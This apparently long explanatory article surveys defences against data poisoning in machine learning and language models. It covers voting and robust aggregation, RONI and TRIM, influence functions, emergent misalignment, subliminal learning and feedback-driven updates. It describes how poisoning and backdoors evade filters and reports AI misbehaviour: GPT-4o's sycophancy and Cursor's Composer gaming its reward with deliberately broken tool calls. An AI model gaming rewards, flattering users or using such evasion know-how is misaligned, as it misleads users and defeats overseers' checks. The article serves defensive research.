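A planted item ends up in only one part, so it can change at most one model's vote. Suppose there are 50 models, and 35 of them classify a road sign as "stop", 12 as "give way" and 3 as something else, so "stop" leads by 23 votes. Each planted item can reduce that lead by at most 2, by turning a "stop" into a "give way". After 11 planted items, the vote is at worst 24 to 23 and the answer is still "stop", but a twelfth could change it. The developer can calculate this limit for each answer without knowing whether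 anyone has planted anything.

This is a proof, so a clever attacker can't get around it. The method reduces accuracy, since each model sees only a fraction of the data. The last column of the results below is the number of images an attacker could add or remove with at least half of the test answers still guaranteed correct.

| Images | Parts | Accuracy without an attack | Images added or removed |
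|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Small photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

The method works well for digits because a model can learn them from a few dozen examples. The photographs are harder to learn, and dividing them into more parts made the individual models so weak that the guarantee got worse. Even the best version tolerated only 9 images out of 50,000.

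According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee extends to backdoors as long as the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data. But protecting a language model against 250 planted documents would take more than 500 separately trained models that all agreed. Their answers would also have to be countable as votes, which is difficult because two language models rarely write the same paragraph. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting methods like this one are already close to the best possible if its conjecture is true. Big improvements would then have to come from models that learn from less data.

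### The honest outlier

Suppose the river site that reported 50 centimetres was right, because a bridge there had trapped debris and the water was about to reach the road. The median would still be 1, the trimmed mean would drop the report, and Krum would give it the worst score. The same would happen to a report from the only car in a fleet that has met a flooded underpass, or the only hospital that has seen a new drug reaction. Voting keeps such reports in the training data, but its guarantee that 9 false images can't change an answer also means that 9 true ones can't.

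The main weakness of filtering by comparison is that comparison alone cannot separate unusual but correct data from faulty data. *FedPCA* (2025) found that participants with rare data and those with wrong labels look alike during training, because the shared model fits both badly. If the server gives such participants more weight, it amplifies errors, and if it gives them less, it loses the rare data. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that schemes for rewarding useful participants can punish honest ones who don't conform.

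*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) measured the effect on real medical data. Earlier studies mostly used 20 to 100 artificial participants, while hospital networks often have fewer than seven members. Malkani used three datasets that kept the original split between four or six hospitals or regions, and simulated attacks by each member in turn. Krum is ruled out with four hospitals because they are too few to meet its condition.

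Even when every hospital was honest, most of the rules gave less influence to the hospital that sent the most unusual updates. In the heart disease data, this was the smallest one, a Swiss hospital with 30 patients in the training set. In the skin lesion data, it was the largest centre, which had 53% of the images. The median gave each of them about half of an equal share of influence.

Replacing plain averaging with the median or Krum affected accuracy very differently depending on the task. For heart disease, the median was slightly more accurate than averaging. For skin lesions, accuracy fell from 49.6% with averaging to 44.3% with the median and 23.2% with Krum.

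One remedy is to give larger hospitals more weight, but a centre with 53% of the weight determines a weighted median on its own, regardless of the other five centres' values. When that centre was the attacker, the attack reduced the weighted median's accuracy by 25 percentage points.

Malkani also trained models without the attacking hospital, to separate the harm of its bad updates from the loss of its honest data. When the largest skin centre attacked, the unweighted median and similar rules lost 7.5 to 10.4 points because the centre's honest data was missing, and only another 2.3 to 3.8 because of the attack. These filters worked fairly well, but losing a large hospital's honest data did more harm than the attack that got past them. A filter that excluded such a hospital by mistake would cause that larger loss without stopping any attack.

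Centered clipping, which shrinks an unusually large update instead of discarding it, was the best compromise in these tests. When every hospital was honest, it scored within 0.2 points of plain averaging on two datasets and 2.5 points better on the third. An attack by the largest hospital lowered its score by 2.9 points or less for heart disease and skin lesions, but by 8.7 points for breast cancer. Malkani used simple models, so these numbers may not hold for larger ones. Shrinking updates still seems sensible, because an honest hospital whose update is unusual keeps some influence.

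*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case. Some federated learning deliberately gives more weight to participants whom the current model serves badly. This makes their honest updates larger, and an unusually large update is a typical sign of an attack. The team added four fake participants to ten honest ones in each round and tried seven attacks. On photographs of ten kinds of object, the worst attack reduced accuracy to 13% with the trimmed mean and 22% with Krum, where guessing would give 10%.

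The team's filter never fell below about 74% on that test. Across all the tests, it rejected at most 9.7% of the honest updates from badly served participants. It relies on outside information, in the form of 20 checked examples of each kind of object, which the server holds. These examples help a participant with an unusual mix of familiar objects, but a participant who had met something entirely new would match none of them, and the filter's guarantees would not cover that participant.

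Average results can hide harm to individual participants. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey, calls robust aggregation "fragile" when honest updates naturally differ, and recommends reporting results for each participant as well as overall. For example, one of Malkani's attacks was the mildest on average for heart disease, but with median aggregation it lowered the worst-served honest hospital's result by 9.5 points.

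An agent that pays invoices faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If nine old invoices from Harlow Timber list one bank account and the tenth lists a different one, comparison will flag the tenth whether the supplier has changed banks or a thief has sent it. The agent can then ask a person, which takes a few minutes per outlier and is practical if outliers are rare and somebody is available.

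### One actor posing as many

Every limit so far depends on counting participants or records, so it fails if one actor can add as many as it likes. In the river example, suppose whoever runs the tenth site registers nine more, and all ten report 50. Ten of the nineteen sites now report 50, so the median is 50 and the nine honest sites look like outliers. Krum also fails, because the ten identical reports are at zero distance from each other and get perfect scores.

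Koh and colleagues point out that getting bad data into a system can be as easy as creating a user account. User ratings have the same weakness, since one person can vote from many accounts.

Voting across separate parts of the data works somewhat better against an attacker with many accounts, because the damage depends on the number of planted items. Ten planted images do the same damage whether they come from one account or ten. But if there is a limit on how much each account may contribute, an attacker can use extra accounts to get around it and plant more items.

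Preventing this takes some control over who can join. A group of four hospitals faces little risk from fake members, because the hospitals all know each other. A member could still claim to have more patients than it does, which would increase its influence under any rule that weights hospitals by size. Malkani's tests assume that nobody does this. Discounting one honest member also loses the most information in a group this small. A public service with a million users loses little by discounting any one of them, but it has a much harder time telling whether they are all different people.

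Sources can also fail to be independent without anyone cheating. If five business directories list Harlow Timber's account as the one ending in 4471, but four of them copied the fifth, they provide only one confirmation. A filter can't detect the copying by comparing the entries, because directories that had each checked with the supplier would also agree. It would need a record of where each directory got the number.

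## Filtering data by its effect on the model

When neither a record's text nor the other records show whether it is harmful, a developer can train the model on it and then test the model on a task with known answers. If the model does worse than before, the filter rejects the record. In principle, this method is less likely to wrongly reject unusual records, since the filter removes only those that make the model worse.

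### Reject On Negative Impact

The idea comes from spam filtering. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied SpamBayes, a spam filter with over 700,000 downloads that learns from the emails it receives. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, they showed that planted emails could make SpamBayes treat ordinary words as signs of spam. When 1% of the training emails were planted, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages.

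Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new email before SpamBayes learns from it:

1. Draw 20 training emails and 50 test emails at random from the labelled emails already collected.
2. Train one copy of the spam filter on the 20 emails, and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
3. Compare how many test emails each copy gets right.
4. Repeat with four more random draws, and reject the new email if the average loss is too large.

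About 25 of the 50 test emails are legitimate. Suppose the spam filter recognises 22 of them on average when trained without the new email and 15 when trained with it, a loss of 7. A second new email, which is ordinary spam, lowers the average from 22 to 19, a loss of 3. With a threshold of 5.5, RONI rejects the first email and keeps the second.

In the actual test, each type of planted email made the filter misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average. No ordinary spam caused more than 4.4 such errors, so RONI rejected every planted email and no ordinary spam. Nelson and colleagues called the test preliminary. It used only 120 pieces of ordinary spam, and a single email has a large effect on a training set of 20 but would have almost none on a set of 10,000.

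RONI also failed against a targeted attack, which made SpamBayes hide one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. That email had not arrived yet, so the test emails could not show the damage. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) found that RONI missed most planted items that each had a small effect, even in a version designed to measure harm to the target. Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy because attackers can respond with items that each do less damage.

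### TRIM and the drug-dosing experiment

RONI requires training two models to test each new item. TRIM, introduced in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018), looks for all the bad records at once. It was designed for regression, which means fitting a formula that predicts a number, as the delivery-time model does.

Suppose a developer has five delivery records and expects one to be false. TRIM picks four at random, here all except the 20-kilometre trip, and finds the *w* that minimises the squared errors on them, which is 2.89. It then checks all five records against this model:

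| Trip | Recorded minutes | Predicted minutes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 10 | 14.4 | 4.4 |
| 10 km | 20 | 28.9 | 8.9 |
| 15 km | 30 | 43.3 | 13.3 |
| 20 km | 40 | 57.8 | 17.8 |
| 10 km (false) | 60 | 28.9 | 31.1 |

TRIM keeps the four records with the smallest errors. This drops the false record and brings back the 20-kilometre trip. Refitting gives *w* = 2, which matches all four records exactly. Another round would change nothing, so TRIM stops.

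TRIM refits the model in rounds, and each round reduces the influence of the planted records. A filter that fit the model only once and discarded whatever fit badly would rely on a model that the planted records had helped to shape. Jagielski and colleagues proved that if there are at most a fifth as many planted records as honest ones, the best possible choice of records gives an average squared error, on most of the honest data, no more than 1.25 times that of a model trained without an attack. TRIM may choose a worse set of records, so the guarantee does not strictly cover it, but in their tests its error stayed within 1% of the clean model's.

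One of those tests used the records of patients on warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose doctors have to set carefully. The model predicted each patient's dose from details such as age, genes and other medicines. When a fifth of the training records were planted, the doses predicted by one type of regression changed by a median of 139%, and by at least 359% for a tenth of patients. No patient received these doses. The team also tried RONI, but on one set of house prices it raised the error by 18% compared with using no defence.

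*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) repeated the warfarin case with only 2% planted records. An improved version of TRIM significantly reduced the number of patients with an unacceptable dose.

These experiments are mainly of historical interest, since the models were simple formulas that took a fraction of a second to fit. TRIM also requires the developer to set the number of records to drop. If the developer sets it to one and there are no false records, TRIM will discard a genuine one, very possibly the record of the van in the snowstorm.

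### Estimating influence without retraining

Training a large language model can take weeks, so retraining it for every document is impractical. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the result of retraining. They combine three quantities: how strongly the document pushes the parameters to change, how much the rest of the data limits that change, and how much the behaviour of interest changes when the parameters do.

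With all five delivery records, the best *w* is 2.47, and the false record's error is 35.3 minutes. The estimated effect of removing it is:

change in *w* ≈ error × kilometres ÷ sum of squared kilometres = 35.3 × 10 ÷ 850 = 0.415

The estimate puts the reduced *w* at about 2.06. Retraining gives 2.00, so the estimate is slightly off but clearly identifies the data responsible.

In a language model, the 850 becomes a table called the Hessian, with a row and a column for every parameter. With 7 billion parameters, the table has 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The pull of a single document is also a list with one number for every parameter, so storing one for each document is impractical, as *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) points out.

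Approximations have made the method possible for large models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied it to models of up to 52 billion parameters. The method is still slow. In *Concept Influence* (2026), Kowal, Paulo and colleagues needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 training examples. At that speed, scoring 100 million documents would take almost four years on the same hardware, although a developer could divide the work among many machines.

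Accuracy is a bigger problem. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the estimates did poorly in most settings. They attributed this to errors in approximating the Hessian and to fine-tuning often stopping before the parameters settle. More basically, they objected that changing a model's parameters doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. *Under the Influence* (2026) adds that the estimates are very sensitive to the randomness of retraining.

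A newer method called MAGIC follows the effect of each example through every step of training. *MAGIC* (2025) tested the method by removing random parts of the training data, retraining, and comparing the results with each method's predictions. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored nearly 1 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while older methods often scored below 0.4. MAGIC was less accurate with 20% removed.

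However, this precision has not yet extended to a full training run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) tested MAGIC on language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters, both tiny by current standards. Over short stretches of training, MAGIC scored between 0.57 and 0.99, while an alternative that needs little compute scored between −0.08 and 0.21. Over a whole run, a quarter of the scores for one model overflowed into meaningless values. A fix removed the overflow, but the repaired scores did not predict the results of retraining.

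### Emergent misalignment

Influence estimates are still worth pursuing because the harm from a piece of data can go well beyond its subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises their finding that the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also began to give toxic answers to general questions. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter coding model, and did not appear when the code was secure or when the request explained that the insecure code was for teaching.

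*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and showed that wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also causes it. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This is a problem for content filters, which are more likely to miss subtle errors.

It is still unclear how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) confirmed it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It usually appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping early often prevented it. *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed ordinary chat data into the training set, and only one of six models became significantly misaligned, giving bad answers 18% of the time.

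By contrast, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, found misalignment in every model they tried. After training on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, one 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time on a set of 44 general questions. The choice of data may explain part of the disagreement, since wrong advice caused more misalignment than insecure code in the GPT-4o experiments. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the measured rate can also shift substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold.

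The safest conclusion is that training on narrow data can cause broad harm but often doesn't. A developer can reduce the risk by stopping training early and mixing in ordinary data, without having to identify any bad examples.

### Persona vectors

According to a leading explanation for emergent misalignment, a language model learns to imitate villains from its original training data, and later training on bad advice strengthens that tendency instead of teaching each mistake separately. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found internal features related to deception and manipulation that grew during this kind of fine-tuning. Strengthening individual features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate almost back to normal. The team also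 searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found stories about villains and domination.

If a trait such as sycophancy corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text, a filter can check whether a training example pushes the model in that direction. This direction is called a persona vector. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes how to extract one. The researcher collects the model's answers under two instructions, first to show the trait and then to avoid it. The persona vector is the average activation over the first set of answers minus the average over the second.

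Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a model's activations average (3, 1) when it plays a villain and (1, 1) when it doesn't. The persona vector is the difference, (2, 0). The answer in a training example has activations (2.5, 4), and the model's own answer to the same question has (1, 4.5), a difference of (1.5, −0.5). Multiplying this difference by the persona vector, number by number, and adding the results gives 2 × 1.5 + 0 × (−0.5) = 3. The positive score predicts that training on this example will make the model more villainous.

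*Persona Vectors* (2025) proposed this score, called the projection difference. The score includes the model's own answer because training on an example that matches what the model would already say changes the model little. Kowal and colleagues scored 1,000 examples this way in 142 seconds, about an eighth of the time influence functions took. Skipping the model's own answer cut this to 57 seconds, at the risk of flagging examples that would not change the model.

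Tests of the scores used four datasets, each with half good and half bad examples, covering offensive opinions, medical advice, insecure code and maths mistakes. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the trait every time. A hybrid of persona vectors and influence functions worked best, but the quick methods matched ordinary influence functions in many cases.

#### What a harmfulness classifier missed

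Paulo and colleagues compared influence scores with WildGuard, a language model that classifies harmful questions and answers. They removed 20% of the bad career advice in different ways and retrained the model:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The 20% WildGuard rated most harmful | no significant change |
| The 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
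| The 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |

WildGuard correctly rated all the advice as harmful, but it didn't identify which pieces did the most to make the model misbehave elsewhere. The comparison put WildGuard at a disadvantage because the dataset contained no good advice to keep. When the team made half the dataset good advice, WildGuard identified the bad half almost perfectly, and filtering with it worked much better.

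The improvement from 45% to 40% is small for a defence. Training on any random 5% of the bad advice made the model about as misaligned as training on all of it, so a developer would have to remove nearly all the bad advice. The scores also worked best on the model that produced them, and the examples that mattered most differed between models.

Paulo and colleagues calculated influence using answers from a model that had already become misaligned, so their method is better suited to finding the cause of a problem than to preventing it. The projection difference requires only the model as it was before training. But the developer has to choose the trait in advance, and a persona vector for sycophancy may not detect data that teaches cruelty.

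### Subliminal learning

In emergent misalignment, a careful reader could see that the advice was wrong. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that shows no visible sign of it. They told one language model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned another model, the student, on the rest. The student often named the teacher's favourite animal when asked for its own.

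The effect appears only with some models. Cloud and colleagues found that it nearly vanished when the teacher was GPT-4o and the student was Alibaba's Qwen. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists of numbers per dataset and found the effect in Qwen and Google's Gemma 3, but not in Meta's Llama 3.1.

The effect also depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. It was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and disappeared when the team trained all the parameters. Nief and colleagues could not check whether this explains the results for OpenAI's models, because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

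The wording around the questions also mattered. Qwen normally named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so in up to 50.4% when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training. With those instructions removed, the figure was about 13%. Nief and colleagues fairly describe the effect as fragile, but it can also be strong. When a different set of instructions was used in both training and testing, the student named the wolf 98% of the time.

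#### Testing filters against hidden preferences

Subliminal learning can also occur between models that are not closely related, so avoiding the output of related models is not enough to prevent it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) hid a preference for the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or Stalin in short answers to ordinary questions, instead of in numbers. The answers contained no obvious reference to the preference, but it passed between models from different companies in nearly all combinations.

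The team tried 11 defences that examine or alter the data. One filter was a language model given a full description of the attack, including the hidden preference. It flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the planted examples, depending on the preference. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was trained on the data that remained after this filtering, it named Catholicism as its favourite religion 66% of the time, about the same as after removing a random tenth of the data. A model trained on clean data almost never did. Having another model paraphrase every answer in the data reduced the figure to 44%.

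Methods that look for clusters and outliers did no better. One of them, Spectral Signatures, is closely related to the spectral filter. A classifier trained on real examples of the attack stopped the preference for Stalin but not the other three. Some of these filters can work on other attacks. The language-model judge and a simpler word-count filter each caught every planted example in a conventional backdoor dataset.

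The attacker had a big advantage in the main experiments, though, because every training example came from the biased teacher. In further tests, the attack's success depended on the share of the data that was planted, unlike in Souly and colleagues' experiments. An outsider who controls a few web pages could therefore do little with this attack. It is a more realistic threat to a developer who downloads a complete fine-tuning dataset or trains on another model's answers. The team did not test whether human readers would notice anything.

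Examining the model after training worked better in the simplest case. When the team asked models about their favourite things, a judge found something odd in every test of models with a hidden preference for Reagan, compared with 30% for a clean model. That false alarm rate is high, but the result shows that developers can sometimes detect an effect in the model even when they can't find its cause in the data. The method doesn't identify which examples to remove, so the developer would have to discard a dataset like this one entirely.

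### Where effect-based filters fail

Measuring an effect only helps if the harm appears during the measurement. Draganov and colleagues also trained models that favoured Catholicism mainly when the user mentioned Reagan. The models mostly answered other questions normally, and the team found them much harder to catch in audits. RONI also misses a backdoor if none of its 50 test emails contains the trigger, because the planted data then doesn't reduce accuracy. Influence estimates have a similar problem, because a developer has to specify the behaviour to trace, which is difficult without knowing the trigger.

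Harm can also require many items acting together. Suppose a backdoor needs 250 planted documents and an attacker plants 500. Removing any one document leaves 499, so the backdoor still works, and each document's individual effect, even measured exactly, is almost zero. Standard influence methods estimate a group's effect by adding up the estimates for its members, as *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) explains, so the estimate for all 500 documents may still be very small.

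Testing documents in batches helps if one batch happens to contain enough planted documents to activate the backdoor. An attacker can prevent this by spreading them evenly. The developer can't test every combination, because even 100 documents can form more than 10³⁰ groups.

Finally, someone has to supply the trusted test data. Nelson and colleagues drew theirs from the same pool of emails that SpamBayes trained on, which is risky if an attacker has already contaminated that pool. Even an entirely accurate test set will lead the filter to reject a true record from a snowstorm if the set contains only deliveries made in good weather.

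Suppose a company tests its payment model on last year's invoices, which list Harlow Timber's old bank account number. Training the model on any record of a new account will lower its score, even if the record is true. If the test set has no invoices from Harlow Timber, true and false records will both pass. The test can separate true records from false ones only if someone has already confirmed the right number with the supplier and added it to the test set.

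## Learning from users after release

A confirmed answer about a supplier's bank details goes out of date when the supplier changes banks. Users are often the first to notice, and many will report the error for free by correcting the answer or pressing a thumbs-down button. But learning from these reports gives anyone with an account some influence over the model that everyone else uses.

### Why a released model stays fixed

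Most language models don't change their parameters during a conversation. A developer could run a training step after every message, but training on new material alone can cause catastrophic forgetting, a rapid loss of what the model had learned. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), providers instead update their models centrally, every few weeks or months.

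Changing a model also invalidates the tests it has passed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) calls this "loss of certification" and considers it a bigger drawback than the computing time required. Benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals apply to one exact set of parameters. *RADE* (2026) therefore recommends changing parameters less often than other parts of a system, and only with regression tests, which check that a model can still do what it could before.

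Research has produced exceptions. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that edited its own parameters to improve at maths, although each session started again from the original parameters.

User data still reaches ordinary models at the next update. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that OpenAI may train later models on individuals' ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, while business customers are opted out by default. If an individual who has opted out rates an answer, such as by pressing thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation.

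### A guarded update

Because this data arrives in batches, a developer can check both the batch and the model it produces before many people depend on them. A careful update might go like this:

1. Collect the feedback and record which account sent it, when, and about which version of the model. This catches nothing by itself, but the developer will need it to remove a bad source later.
2. Limit how much each account can contribute. This stops one very active user from dominating the update. It doesn't stop somebody with many accounts, or a bias that most users share.
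3. Screen what remains for spam, abuse and known attacks. A plausible false statement will usually pass.
4. Train a candidate, a new version that no user sees yet, so that any harm stays inside the company.
5. Test the candidate on fixed cases. This catches lost skills and any fault that somebody thought to write a test for.
6. Release it to a small share of users and compare their experience with everyone else's. This catches common problems that the test writers didn't imagine, as long as users dislike them.
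7. Release it to everyone and keep monitoring. This can catch rare or slow problems, but only after they have affected people.
8. If something is wrong, roll back to the previous version. This corrects future answers but can't recover a payment or undo a decision that somebody made on bad advice.

A small release is a weak test for rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, a trial of 5,000 conversations has about a 39% chance of including at least one example, and somebody still has to recognise it. Backdoors are even harder to find this way because ordinary users almost never type the trigger.

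Checking corrections takes time. If Harlow Timber really changes banks and its customers correct the model the next day, a monthly update could leave the old account number in place for four weeks. The delay also protects users, because a false correction does no harm while it is in the queue. When a fact is urgent, a developer can put a confirmed correction in the model's input instead of waiting for the next update to its parameters.

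### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version was too sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

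A made-up example shows how that can happen. A user asks whether to quit a job to sell an app that nobody has tried:

| Answer | Main signal | User rating | Main signal only | 70% main, 30% rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Training favours the candid answer when it uses the main signal alone. Once ratings count for 30%, it slightly favours the flattering answer, even though the main signal hasn't changed.

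OpenAI had done most of the checks in a guarded update. The new version did well on fixed tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

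The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These are all forms of approval, which the update had just trained the model to win. A test that relies on the same signal as the training tends to miss the faults that signal causes.

OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. By then, the update had been live for some users for about five days.

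There was no attacker in GPT-4o's case, unlike Tay's. Users rated answers sincerely, and OpenAI thinks their ratings probably amplified the problem because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. Many users shared that preference, so a limit on each account would have made little difference, and comparing the ratings with each other would have confirmed the preference.

The evidence for this explanation comes only from OpenAI, whose account gives no measurements and doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Still, the company acted as though it believed the explanation. In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to let testers' doubts block a release even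 when the numbers look good.

### What one hostile user can do

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single user could deliberately cause harm through ratings. Their simulated attacker could write prompts and rate answers, as any user can, but couldn't write the answers or access the training system. The team ran the attack on an open 7-billion-parameter model and checked the results on another of the same size.

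In the main tests, the model trained on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 200 of them planted. When the team then asked it questions with two possible answers, it chose the claim that an invented animal was real 65% of the time, up from 5% before training. It chose false financial news about 81% of the time, up from 34%, and insecure code 53% of the time. Its scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only general ability would have approved the update.

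As in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the data. One determined person could rate 100 answers in an afternoon, and with 100 planted examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time.

But choosing between two answers is an easy test for the attacker. When the team asked open questions, the model wrote the insecure code in 60% of its answers. The false facts had no clear effect with up to 2,000 planted examples, but with 5,000 in a set of 10,000, a false fact appeared in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to replace what it knows. If so, it would be difficult to plant a false account number for Harlow Timber and easier to plant a habit of skipping security checks, which is arguably worse in an agent that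 can edit software without approval.

The results also depended on how the developer trains on ratings. Hillel and colleagues report much lower figures under a second common training method, 11% for two-answer questions and 5% for open ones, though they describe the effect as comparable. They didn't test commercial systems, whose providers may have their own safeguards and far more than 10,000 ordinary ratings to dilute the planted ones.

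The experiment is a good reason to limit each account's influence. If an update accepted at most five ratings per account, planting 100 examples would take 20 accounts, which would stop a casual attacker but probably not an organised group.

### Updating every few hours

AI companies usually take weeks or months to update a model, but Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates some of its models much faster. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Programmers press a key to accept a suggestion, so their ordinary use of the editor provides constant feedback on the model.

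In their simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average score for showing a suggestion is:

0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. Training therefore teaches the model to make no suggestion when the chance is below 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore probably accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

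The method depends on speed because it estimates how to improve the current model from that model's own suggestions. After an update, the old suggestions come from an earlier version. In 2025, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next step. A month of careful checking would leave the data too old for this kind of learning.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's programming agent. Cursor can release a new version every five hours, after running a set of fixed tests on it. In a comparison between groups of users, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

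The main problem they report is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers want. Composer calls software tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to exploit this filter by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the failure then never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and scoring them as failures.

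Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written. Some extra questions might have been useful, but the reward didn't limit them, and the share of answers with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with than a simulation does, so each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". This is plausible when the hack annoys people, as a broken tool call does, but less convincing when they like the result, as early users of the sycophantic GPT-4o did. Whether an edit stays in the code is a better measure than a thumbs-up, but insecure code can stay for years if nobody notices the flaw. Neither Cursor post discusses hostile users or a limit on each account's influence.

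Fast updates also complicate rollback. OpenAI took about three days to realise that its GPT-4o update was faulty. At one update every five hours, Cursor could release 14 more versions in that time, each trained on users' reactions to the one before. It would then have to find the last good version and discard everything the later ones had learned.

Other companies may soon face these problems. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory, whose clients include Nvidia, sells a service that automatically retrains customers' models on feedback from their products.

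### What repeated updates can withstand

An attacker who misses one update can try again at the next. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied when a model that learns from one batch after another can still reach the right answer. Their theory covers methods that fit each new batch while keeping the model close to its previous version. For a model with one parameter, like the delivery-time model, this amounts to a weighted average:

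new *w* = *c* × old *w* + (1 − *c*) × the value that fits the new batch

The developer chooses *c*, between 0 and 1, and can change it at every update. A higher *c* makes the model change less at each update. Suppose the right value of *w* is 2, *w* starts at 0, and *c* is 0.5. Honest batches move *w* to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and eventually very close to 2. If an attacker shifts every batch so that it points to 2.5, *w* moves to 1.25, then 1.88, then 2.19, and eventually close to 2.5.

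Raising *c* slows the attack and honest learning equally. If the developer raises *c* enough that the model never reaches 2.5, the model will never reach 2 either, even when nobody is attacking. Hu and Duan use this argument to prove that no method of this kind can guarantee the right answer when attacks push in a consistent direction and the number of poisoned batches grows in proportion to the total, even if each push is small.

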